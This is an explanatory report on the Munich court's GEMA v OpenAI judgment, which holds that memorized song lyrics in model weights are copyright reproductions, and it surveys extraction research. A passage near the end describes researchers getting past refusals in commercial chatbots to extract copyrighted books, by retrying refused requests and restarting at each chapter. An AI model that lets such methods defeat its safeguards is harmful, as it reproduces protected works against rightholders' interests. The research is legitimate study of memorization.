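# Memorized song lyrics in model weights as copyright reproduction in GEMA v OpenAI

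## The dispute, the law and how a language model is trained

In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court I held on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain unlawful copies of the lyrics of nine German songs. It also held that OpenAI infringed copyright again when ChatGPT, the chatbot built on those models, showed the lyrics to users.

Unusually, the judges treated the model itself, in essence a very large file of numbers, as an object with a copy inside it. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) compares this with Kadrey, an American ruling on AI training, where memorization came up only as a risk that a model might print protected text and so harm the market for it. An English court had reached the opposite conclusion to Munich's in a suit by the picture agency Getty. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026)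 notes this conflict in its report on a second Munich ruling, of July 2026, against the music generator Suno. German legal writers had argued over the question for years, and the Munich court attributed part of their disagreement to the different facts they assumed (paragraph 166).

### The parties and the course of the case

GEMA is a collecting society. Composers, lyricists and music publishers transfer rights in their works to it, and it exercises those rights on their behalf (paragraph 2). GEMA says it has around 100,000 members. It presented the suit as a test case to settle whether AI providers in Europe must pay authors.

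Bavaria's legal database lists the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). The published text omits the defendants' names, but Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* identifies them as OpenAI Ireland Ltd and OpenAI LLC. OpenAI LLC offered ChatGPT to European users from its launch on 30 November 2022, and OpenAI Ireland Ltd took over the service for the European Economic Area on 14 December 2023 (paragraph 3). The chatbot and its models run on servers at several locations in that area, including one in Germany (paragraph 4). Because copyright is territorial and GEMA sought protection in Germany, the court applied German law (paragraph 157).

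The nine lyrics are "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "36 Grad" by Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer, "Bochum" and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer, "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey, "Junge" by Jan Vetter, and three songs by Rolf Zuckowski: "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" (paragraph 5). They include recent hits, older classics, a Christmas song and a birthday song. GEMA signed special agreements with the writers and publishers of these lyrics in late 2024. The writers granted it the exclusive right to use the lyrics in AI systems, for both training and output (paragraphs 6 and 148).

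The parties agreed that OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics (paragraphs 12 and 172), which is often hard to establish in such cases. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025 and presented GPT-5 that August, three months before the judgment (paragraph 8).

On 19 December 2023 GEMA wrote to OpenAI's parent company about a notice on GEMA's website reserving its repertoire against automated text and data mining (paragraph 32). On 6 November 2024 its lawyers sent the defendants a formal warning letter, the usual step in Germany before a copyright suit (paragraph 33). GEMA filed the action on 13 November. It lists several of the songwriters, including Grönemeyer, Mey and Zuckowski, as supporters of the suit.

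The oral hearing took place on 29 September 2025 (paragraph 122). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Munich Regional I Court preliminarily indicates OpenAI liable for copyright infringement* (2025) relays the commentator Florian Mueller's report that the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, "left no doubt" in her opening outline that the panel considered OpenAI liable. The judgment came six weeks later and largely followed that outline. GEMA lost only its side claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights (paragraphs 301 to 307).

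OpenAI appealed, and the judgment is not final until the appeal ends. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, reported on 12 December 2025 that OpenAI, in early indications of its grounds, stressed how much the ruling matters beyond the company, for Germany and the EU, because it treats a model as a copy of its training data. The appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court (6 U 3662/25 e) and was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the music site laut.de mentioned it in *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the Suno ruling. OpenAI had estimated a wait of about 18 months for the appeal hearing (paragraph 314), which points to spring 2027.

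### From text to weights and back to text

German judgments set out the undisputed facts first, and these include the court's description of the technology (paragraphs 13 to 26). The invented sentence *the baker hid the key under the clock* will illustrate that description.

Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each distinct token its own whole number. The sentence might become 5, 812, 97, 5, 340, 61, 5, 1204, where 5 stands for "the". The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers that places the token close to others of related meaning, and adds a second vector for the token's position in the sequence (paragraphs 15 and 17).

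These vectors pass through many layers of small computing units called artificial neurons. Every connection between neurons has a weight, a number that determines how strongly a signal passes along it (paragraph 14). The weights and the other numbers set during training are called the model's parameters, but this report uses "weights" and "parameters" interchangeably. GPT models also have an attention mechanism, which raises or lowers each input token's influence according to its importance for the task.

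Training sets the model's weights. The developer feeds in *the baker hid the key under the*, and the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. An optimization procedure compares the result with the token that actually followed, "clock", and adjusts all the weights slightly to make "clock" more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. If the baker sentence appears only once, it has little effect, and the weights mostly reflect patterns that many sentences share, for example that a noun tends to follow "under the" and that keys lie under mats more often than under clocks. If the sentence appears on thousands of web pages, the small adjustments add up, and the model may give "clock" a probability close to 100 percent after those seven tokens, even though a clock is an unusual place to hide a key.

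A further stage adjusts the weights using human ratings and selected prompts with ideal answers, so that the model gives useful and polite replies (paragraph 16).

When somebody later types a prompt, the model performs the same kind of computation. It produces a raw score for every possible next token, called a logit, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 percent. Decoding is the step that picks an actual token from these probabilities. Its best-known setting is the temperature. With *z* for a token's score and *T* for the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

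p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens *j*. Suppose that at temperature 1 "clock" has 90 percent, "mat" 8 and "bed" 2. At temperature 0.5 "clock" rises to about 99 percent, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 69. By convention, temperature 0 means that the system always takes the most probable token (paragraph 19). Other settings confine the choice to a fixed number of top candidates, or fix the starting value of the random number generator so that the same random numbers come up again (paragraphs 20 and 21). The system appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole sequence through the model again for the next one, until the answer is complete (paragraph 22).

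Because the system draws one token at a time, the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the text. If the right token has a probability of 99 percent at every step, random drawing will reproduce a 50-token verse without error about 60 percent of the time. At 90 percent per token, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. A text can therefore have strongly influenced the weights and still come out with wrong words.

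GEMA argued that a trained model is a fixed mathematical function that returns the same probabilities whenever it receives the same input. It said that chance enters only afterwards, through a decoding step that OpenAI designed and could switch off (paragraphs 36 and 37). OpenAI replied that its technology has no separate decoding algorithm after the model, and that no probabilities exist in the model until a user enters a prompt (paragraphs 77 and 78). It added that always choosing the most likely token can make a model repeat itself in a loop (paragraph 79).

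The two accounts are closer on the second point than they sound. The probabilities are computed only when a prompt is processed, but the weights and the prompt together determine them, apart from minor numerical variation in how computers carry out the arithmetic. Whether that is legally enough for a copy to exist is a separate question.

### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Memorization is a state of the trained model in which its weights encode a particular training text strongly enough for the model to output it again. In the example, the model has memorized the baker sentence if its weights make it reliably continue "the baker hid" through to "clock". Regurgitation is the event of memorized text appearing in an answer, word for word or nearly so, such as when a user asks for a bedtime story and the model outputs the baker sentence. Extraction is a deliberate attempt to get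 training text out of a model, usually as a test. For example, a researcher types the first few words of the baker sentence and checks whether the rest follows.

A model can memorize a text without ever outputting it, because a filter may block the text or nobody may ask for it. Output that matches a known text is also weaker evidence of memorization than it seems, since a chatbot with web search may have just retrieved the text, and a short phrase may match by chance.

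Much of the case depends on whether memorization is distinct from regurgitation. GEMA insisted that it is, because memorization concerns the information in the model and regurgitation concerns only the output (paragraph 35). OpenAI argued that memorization is merely researchers' name for a model's ability to generate text identical to training text when it receives certain prompts, and is therefore another word for regurgitation (paragraph 82). If OpenAI is right, the copy exists only in the model's answers. LG München I sided with GEMA. It defined memorization as what occurs when training does more than draw information from a text, and the complete text ends up in the weights (paragraph 169).

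### Reproduction, exceptions and the role of EU law

Copyright gives authors several exclusive rights, the oldest of which is the right to control copying. Article 2 of the EU's 2001 InfoSoc Directive calls copying "reproduction" and covers it "in any form", whatever method is used. A copy can be partial or short-lived, and it can be made from another copy instead of the original. The Court of Justice of the European Union has applied this even to fleeting fragments of a broadcast in a satellite decoder's memory (paragraph 179). Section 16 of Germany's Copyright Act also provides this right, and German courts applying it require a physical fixation of the work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly (paragraph 180).

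Fixation means that the work is embodied in a physical medium, such as paper, vinyl or a memory chip. An unrecorded live recital is not fixed. For the second element, perceptibility, CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* distinguishes direct from indirect perception. A reader perceives a printed lyric directly, while a lyric on a record needs a record player, and indirect perception is enough. A dispute over model weights is therefore about whether they embody a lyric and whether technical aids can make it perceptible.

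A reproduction can be lawful if the rightholder has consented or if a legal exception permits that kind of use without consent. The exception that matters most for AI covers text and data mining, and is found in Article 4 of the EU's DSM Directive of 2019 and section 44b of the German Act. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of works to obtain information from them, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone may use such information, and copyright does not restrict the analysis itself (paragraph 194). But a computer can seldom analyse a text without first copying it into a suitable format. The exception allows these preparatory copies because they are taken to serve only the analysis and not to affect the author's market for the work. For the same reason, the law provides no payment for them (paragraph 195). Rightholders can opt out, as GEMA said it had done.

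Both German provisions implement EU directives. A directive requires every member state to achieve a stated result through its own legislation, and national courts must interpret that legislation in line with the directive. "Reproduction" is also a concept of EU law with one meaning in all member states (paragraph 177). So when a Munich court decides whether model weights contain a reproduction, it is also interpreting Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive. Its interpretation does not bind courts in other member states, but a ruling by the Court of Justice would bind courts throughout the EU.

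GEMA, the claimant and eventual winner, asked the Munich judges to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. A court of first instance may do so but doesn't have to, and the judges declined because they had no doubts about either directive (paragraphs 309 to 311). They also expected the answer to come from C-250/25, a Hungarian case on AI and copyright then pending before the Court of Justice (paragraph 312). Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that a reference remains possible on appeal. If the case reaches Germany's Federal Court of Justice, that court would generally have to refer any unresolved question of EU law.

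### Three phases

LG München I divided the life of a model into phases to identify which copy was at issue (paragraph 166). Each phase involves a different act that could be the infringement. The court took the phases from a 2016 article by the legal scholar Gerald Spindler and a 2024 judgment of the Hamburg Regional Court about LAION, an organisation that compiles datasets for AI training.

| Phase | What happens | Candidate for the infringing act | Position in GEMA v OpenAI |
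|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparing the corpus | The developer gathers texts and converts them into machine-readable form | The copies in the training corpus | Outside the dispute (paragraph 200) |
| 2. Training the model | Software analyses the corpus and sets the weights | A copy in the weights | Infringement (paragraphs 165 to 167) |
| 3. Using the model | Users type prompts and the chatbot answers | Copies on users' devices and in the stored chat history; making the lyrics available to the public | Separate infringement (paragraphs 257 to 274) |

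Sources describe the stages of training differently. Engineers call the first and longest stretch "pre-training", and the court's technical description uses the term for everything from converting the text to forming the weights (paragraph 15), which spans phases 1 and 2. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) uses "pre-training phase" only for compiling the corpus. CMS describes the storage of lyrics in the model as happening after training, whereas the court placed it within training, in phase 2 (paragraph 167). The timing matters because the mining exception covers copies made for an analysis, which in this case is the training itself.

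The legal question also changes from phase to phase. Nobody doubts that a text file in a training corpus is a copy, so the argument there is about whether the mining exception covers it and whether the rightholder opted out in time and in the right form. With the weights, people disagree about whether there is a copy at all, and the exception matters only if there is one. At the output stage, anyone can compare the words on the screen with the original, and the main question is who put them there. OpenAI argued that the user alone makes that copy, by writing the prompt (paragraph 106).

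## The evidence that the lyrics were in the weights

GEMA had no access to GPT-4's weights, and would have seen only numbers if it had, so it had to argue from ChatGPT's answers. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the nine lyrics, compared the answers with the originals and concluded that the lyrics must be in the model. OpenAI disputed both the test and the conclusion, but LG München I sided with GEMA on both.

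### GEMA's test

The lawyers asked very simple questions (paragraph 27). They gave a song's title and asked for its text and who had written it. They also asked for the chorus, then the first and second verses. Apart from the title, the questions contained none of the lyrics. For each song the lawyers filed a screenshot of the chat as Exhibit K 2, and Exhibit K 3 set the answers beside the original texts (paragraph 30).

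The lawyers sent some queries to the ordinary chatbot running GPT-4 and others to custom agents running GPT-4o, using several accounts (paragraph 29). A custom agent is a version of ChatGPT that a paying user sets up with standing instructions. The lawyers instructed theirs to act as an expert on song lyrics that knows every lyric and can reproduce it correctly and in full. They also switched off web search in the agents, and according to the judgment, the chatbot did not search the web for any of these answers.

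The lawyers then asked the chatbot for the lyrics again and for each song's guitar chords, following up with a request for the words when the chatbot gave only chords (paragraph 31). These chats fill another eight exhibits. GEMA argued that the lyrics came out consistently and that the variation was mainly in the chatbot's opening and closing remarks (paragraphs 42 and 43).

The answers were not exact, however. The chatbot had changed the wording of all nine lyrics (paragraph 137).

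The test dealt with the two most obvious other sources of the text, the prompt and the web, but it seems to have lacked a control group. GEMA could have asked the same questions about songs released after the models' training ended. If the chatbot had invented verses that shared little more than a title with the real ones, this would have shown what it produces from a general knowledge of pop songs. Paragraphs 27 to 31 describe no such comparison, and they do not give the number of queries or failures.

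### OpenAI's objections and the riddle

OpenAI said that GEMA's lawyers had provoked the answers by trying their prompts repeatedly and by making the model less neutral when they set up the agents as lyrics experts (paragraph 88). It also said that GEMA's own exhibits showed inconsistent results (paragraph 87), and that nearly all the answers were hallucinations, meaning text that a model makes up, and therefore not regurgitation (paragraph 89).

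OpenAI submitted a riddle to show how a user can provoke an output (paragraph 173). The prompt consisted of 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer, and an instruction to join the answers into one lower-case sentence. The tasks included finding another word for "without breath", multiplying six by six, and giving the surname of the goalkeeper Manuel who won the 2014 World Cup with Germany. The 13 answers made up two lines from the chorus of "Atemlos" and two from the chorus of "36 Grad".

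The judges agreed that users can provoke outputs, but they thought OpenAI's example helped GEMA. OpenAI had needed a series of tasks that steered the chatbot word by word and away from the songs' meaning. GEMA had asked for songs by name in a few plain questions, which the judges found far removed from such steering (paragraph 174).

The contrast is sound, but the judges went further and wrote that the riddle supported the finding that the models had memorized the lyrics. It is hard to see how, because the tasks determine every word, and a model that had never encountered "Atemlos" could solve the riddle just as well.

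Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem with an even cruder prompt in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They told a version of OLMo 2, a language model with public training data, to repeat passages they supplied. It did so at the same rate for 3,000 passages from its training data as for 3,000 passages that were not in it. They also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method worked for a famous saying by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. If a method can make a model produce text it has never seen, the method's success with training text is no evidence of memorization.

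Unlike OpenAI's riddle, GEMA's questions do not have this defect. The instruction to act as a lyrics expert may have made the chatbot more likely to attempt an answer, or to invent one. But the instruction contained no words from any of the songs, so it cannot explain why the chatbot produced the right words.

### From matching text to memorization

Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics. The prompts did not contain the lyrics, and the chatbot did not look them up. GEMA therefore inferred that a long lyric in an answer must have come from the training data through the weights. The judges held that comparing the training data with the output is sufficient proof where the training data are known, the prompts simple and the texts long enough (paragraph 171). They ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex (paragraph 175).

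They cited *The Files are in the Computer*, an article by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, for this last point. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) repeats the article's remark that a model "is not a magical portal" to some other source of text.

Some arithmetic shows how much work length does. The probability that a model outputs a given passage of 35 tokens, perhaps four lines of a song, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

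P = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(35),

where p(t) is the probability of the right token at position *t*, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. For simplicity, let every token have the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Passage comes out whole | At most three tokens wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.70 | more than 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 3 in 100 billion | 2 in 10 million |

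If a model gave each correct token in the passage a probability of only 0.5, it would need about 34 billion attempts on average to reproduce the whole passage. A model that reproduces it within a few attempts must have given those tokens much higher probabilities, most likely because it was trained on this very text.

The same arithmetic weakens OpenAI's complaint about repeated testing. If GEMA's lawyers had tried 1,000 times and filed only the best result, the chance of getting a whole passage with a probability of 0.5 per token would still be about 3 in 100 million. Picking the best of many attempts exaggerates how often the model outputs a lyric, but it is very unlikely to produce a long match if the model hasn't memorized the lyric.

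A probability of 0.5 per token is also generous for text that a model has never seen. Cooper and colleagues tested this in their book study by running Llama 3.1 models on a novel published in 2025, after the models' training data had been collected. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no 50-token passage in the novel reached a probability of 1 in a quadrillion, which corresponds to an average of almost exactly 0.5 per token.

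Reproducing a short passage is much weaker evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues had OLMo 2 32B continue passages from Wikipedia articles, some from its training data and some written later, and checked whether the next ten tokens were right. The model got them right for 7.5 percent of the training passages and 1.8 percent of the later ones. So about a quarter of its correct continuations of training passages could have come from ordinary prediction rather than memorization.

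This may matter more for some of the nine songs than for others. OpenAI described the reproduction of "36 Grad" and "Männer" as fragmentary (paragraph 104), and a few scattered phrases would prove less than a full verse. When a chorus repeats within an answer, only its first appearance counts as evidence, because the model can copy the later ones from the text it has already produced.

Models can also output long passages that their training data did not contain in that exact form. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a series of small models for *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) and collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete when given the first half. They deleted these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the deleted sequences. With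 a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent.

This happened mostly because near-duplicates or shorter pieces of the deleted sequences had remained in the data, or because the sequences followed a pattern such as counting. The finding makes it harder to prove from a model's output that a developer used a particular file, but nobody had to prove that in the Munich case. If a model learned "Über den Wolken" from two slightly different copies on two websites, it still learned Reinhard Mey's lyric.

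Liu and colleagues give OpenAI some support on terminology. They use "memorization" for a model's capacity to generate near-copies of training examples under suitable prompts, and say they do not mean that a model "contains" its training data in the sense that anyone could retrieve any item at will. This is close to the definition OpenAI urged the court to adopt. Researchers can agree on what a model will output and still disagree about whether "contains" is the right word.

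### Errors in the answers

The changed words are the most awkward feature of GEMA's evidence, because the usual argument from chance concerns exact matches. The right-hand column of the table allows up to three wrong tokens out of 35, assuming that the model returns to the lyrics after each mistake. This tolerance makes a match more likely at every per-token probability, but a few errors still don't undermine the inference that the lyrics were in the weights. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 would produce such a near-match in about half of its attempts, while one at 0.5 would do so about twice in ten million.

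GEMA said that the model contained the lyrics complete and unaltered, and that the random choice of tokens during decoding introduced the errors (paragraph 42). But errors can also come from the weights. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) examines a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that the model Llama 1 13B continues correctly with a probability of 0.143. A slightly different version has a probability of 0.148. When the system always takes the most probable token, which removes all randomness from decoding, it produces this incorrect version every time.

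The researchers mention training on several editions of a book as one possible reason for such variants. Lyrics circulate on the web in many faulty transcriptions, so the models may well have been trained on several versions of the nine songs. GEMA's claim that the models held the texts unaltered was probably too strong, but GEMA did not need it, because even a faulty version of a verse must have a source.

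In the *Gatsby* example, the exact wording also accounts for only a small part of what the model had learned. Cooper and colleagues added up the probabilities of the versions they found with at most five token changes and got at least 0.716, about five times the figure for the exact text. In the larger Llama 2 70B, they found 1,606 passages of the novel that a test for exact matches would have missed. For 1,289 of these, the model could not have produced the exact text under the decoding settings they used. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. OpenAI's division of outputs into word-for-word regurgitation and hallucination does not cover these near-exact copies.

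The judges found that the models had memorized the lyrics because the lyrics were clearly recognizable in the answers (paragraph 172). They did not count errors, and their standard is looser than any that these researchers apply.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) endorses the inference from extraction to encoding, but only for the portions of a text that a model generates. If a model outputs a chorus and two verses, that is evidence only that its weights encode those parts of the song. Under the court's definition, memorization involves taking over the training text completely (paragraph 169), and GEMA's exhibits may not have shown this for every song. This did not affect the injunction, because it covers the lyrics "in whole or in part".

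### Evidence that nobody produced

Token probabilities would have been a more direct measurement. OpenAI's programming interface can return the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens before temperature and sampling affected the choice (paragraph 23). Both sides accepted that researchers can use such values to distinguish memorized output from other output, even without knowing the training data (paragraph 26). OpenAI, which has the weights, could have run each lyric through the models and reported the probability of every token. Values typical of unseen songs would have badly damaged GEMA's case. The judges mention no such figures from either side when they explain why they were convinced.

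GEMA argued that this gap should count against OpenAI. German courts can presume a fact if experience shows that it typically follows from other facts. GEMA said that a system that takes in a text and later outputs the same text has typically stored it, and that only OpenAI could see what happened in between (paragraph 51). OpenAI answered that no such rule of experience exists, and that it had fully explained how its models work (paragraph 98).

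The judges said they were convinced that the lyrics were in the models, under the provision of the German Code of Civil Procedure that lets judges weigh evidence freely (paragraph 168). They cited the exhibits and published research, and did not rely on a presumption.

### Extraction from open-weight models

That research had begun with *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), the first paper the court cites for the existence of memorization (paragraph 169). They already recognized that a model repeating text supplied in the prompt does not prove memorization. They excluded such prompts by an explicit exception because they found no definition that ruled them out.

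In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Nasr's team counted only strings of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, that exactly matched a collection of text of the kind that developers probably use for training. The longest string ran to slightly more than 4,000 characters, longer than most song lyrics. So two years before the judgment there was published evidence that a model behind ChatGPT had memorized texts of this size.

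Such studies mostly reported how much a model memorizes on average, but a copyright claim concerns a particular work. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues measured memorization of individual books. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. Half of the books were a random sample. The rest included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

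Researchers who have a model's weights can run the real text through the model once and read off the probability of each token, without waiting for a passage to appear in an answer. Cooper's team cut the books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens and computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.001, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token.

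By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had memorized about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The next table gives results at stricter thresholds, with *Sandman Slim* for comparison. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is the lead plaintiff in the American suit against Meta. The developers of all three models had used Books3.

| Model | Book | Share of the book in passages with probability of at least 0.01 | At least 0.1 | At least 0.5 |
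|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the models had memorized little of most of the 200 books, as with *Sandman Slim*. Memorization was higher for popular books, especially in the largest and newest Llama models. Model size alone does not explain the differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized 4 and 6 percent.

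Longer prompts also extracted more text. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80 percent with 800. A failed attempt at extraction is therefore poor evidence that a text is absent from the weights. This bears on OpenAI's objection that the lyrics came out inconsistently, because a model that has learned a text may still fail to reproduce it when the prompt or the random sampling changes.

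Cooper's team also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could produce a whole book in one go. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter* and little help beyond inserted chapter headings, it generated a nearly complete copy of the 304-page novel, which scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case.

To check for false alarms, they ran the procedure on Microsoft's Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. In one of the books, Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 could complete passages in only four small areas. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from websites. A well-known song lyric is more like these quotations than like a chapter of a novel, because it is short and appears on many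 sites. The Munich judges also considered frequent repetition in the training data the most likely cause of memorization (paragraph 170).

The parties in Munich had argued about how common memorization is. GEMA put it at no less than 1 percent of the training data (paragraph 70) and said that OpenAI called it a "rare bug" (paragraph 69). The averages in these studies are of the same order as GEMA's figure. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3. For OLMo 2 32B and passages from Wikipedia, Cooper and colleagues found 1.4 percent with exact matching and 2.6 percent when they allowed up to five changes in 50 tokens. For Wikipedia articles written after the model's training, the results were near zero. But a model can average 0.6 percent and still have almost all of *Harry Potter* in its weights, so the average is almost no evidence about a particular work.

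A model can also have learned a passage without any realistic chance of outputting it. Cooper and colleagues compared books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on with similar books that it had not. Depending on the book, a 50-token passage stood out from unseen text once the model's probability of outputting it reached between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Nobody could extract a passage that unlikely by asking, however often they tried. The researchers therefore use the term "extractable memorization" only if a passage is also nearly certain to come out within a realistic number of attempts. GEMA's lyrics came out in reply to ordinary questions, so they were far more likely to be output than passages near those thresholds. How easily a text must come out before the law should treat the weights as a copy is a separate question.

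Most of these studies come from overlapping teams around Cooper, who also co-wrote one of the articles that the Munich court relied on, so independent replication would be welcome. A bias towards rightholders seems unlikely, though, since Lemley and Cooper disclose that Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented defendants including Meta and Anthropic in several American copyright suits over AI.

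### Extraction from commercial chatbots

Open-weight models like those in the book study simply continue a text. Commercial models have been trained to decline some requests, and their providers add filters. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they could extract books from four commercial models despite these safeguards. They tried 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States, and mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

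| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening of the book when simply asked to. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to overcome safeguards. They used different settings for each model and warn against reading the figures as a ranking. Most of their attempts with other books recovered 10 percent or less. They could not extract one of the 13 books, a romance novel called *The Duchess War*, from any model, nor a novel from July 2025 that they had added as a control.

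GPT-4.1 is the only OpenAI model in the study, and its 4 percent still amounts to about 3,200 words. All of them came from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried the requests it had refused, they recovered more text, so the refusals had hidden some of what GPT-4.1 had memorized. OpenAI told the Munich court that it takes many measures to stop its models from generating training text (paragraph 83). Such measures could explain some of the inconsistency in GEMA's exhibits.

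The study also shows why the court's looser standard could matter in a closer case. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 generated a long continuation with the novel's characters and events, but in different words. A reader would recognize the book at once, yet Ahmed's team found no passage that met their criterion and counted the result as zero. A lyric that is merely recognizable in an answer might likewise be reconstructed from general knowledge of the song. The further the wording departs from the original, the more a court would need a measurement such as token probabilities.

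To recover *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers had to ask the model to continue the text 480 times, which cost about $120. The run with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3. In both runs they supplied the book's opening words, whereas GEMA's lawyers supplied a song title.

Neither book study tested songs, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The studies make it very plausible that a large model would memorize a famous lyric, but they found that memorization differed between works and between models, so the proof has to come from the songs and models in dispute. GEMA provided that proof for nine lyrics in two models. Its screenshots cannot be used to estimate how much of its remaining repertoire those models had memorized.

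## Why the court held that memorized lyrics are a reproduction

After LG München I found that the lyrics were in the models, it still had to explain why this was a reproduction in the legal sense, since a singer who knows "Über den Wolken" by heart is not considered to have made an unlawful copy. In paragraphs 176 to 190, the court started from the EU concept of reproduction and took a working definition from German case law. It then applied both parts of that definition, physical fixation and perceptibility, to the models' weights.

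### The legal test

Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive lists kinds of reproduction but doesn't define the term, so the judges relied on its wording and purpose. Under Recital 21, in the directive's explanatory preamble, a broad definition is needed to make the law certain throughout the internal market. The judges also cited Infopaq, a 2009 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a Danish company that scanned newspaper articles and kept eleven-word extracts. The Court emphasized the broad phrases in Article 2, such as "in any form" (paragraph 177).

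Infopaq also established that copying part of a text can count as reproduction. The legal scholar Giancarlo Frosio notes in *Copyright in Formaldehyde* (2025) that even eleven words can qualify if they reflect the author's own intellectual creation. This helps GEMA, because some of the matching passages were short. The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz reports on his blog TechnoLlama that they included 25 consecutive words from "36 Grad", just over 70 words from "Über den Wolken" and as few as 15 from some of the other songs.

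A reproduction also does not have to be identical to the original. The Munich court cited rulings that treat a digitized book, a compressed MP3 file and a thumbnail image as reproductions, and it noted that section 16 of the German Copyright Act applies however the copy is made (paragraph 178).

The Munich judges took their definition of reproduction from the case law of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which requires a physical fixation that can make the work perceptible (paragraph 180). They thought the EU Court of Justice had implicitly adopted the same test in Pelham, a dispute over a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk recording. They found a clearer statement of the test in the opinion of Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role was to propose a solution to the EU Court before it ruled.

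The appeal could expose a weakness in this reasoning, because the EU concept of reproduction governs and the judges themselves said that EU law does not firmly define it. They expected an answer from C-250/25, a Hungarian case in which Szpunar has since addressed the subject again. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he concludes that using protected works to train language models involves acts of reproduction, and he discusses the trained model separately. But he considers the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing suggests that Google trained its models on the claimant's articles. He also warns that some of his views on those questions are provisional. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under deliberation since the opinion of 3 November 2026. If the Court of Justice follows him, its ruling will not settle whether a model's weights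 can be a copy.

### Fixation in the weights

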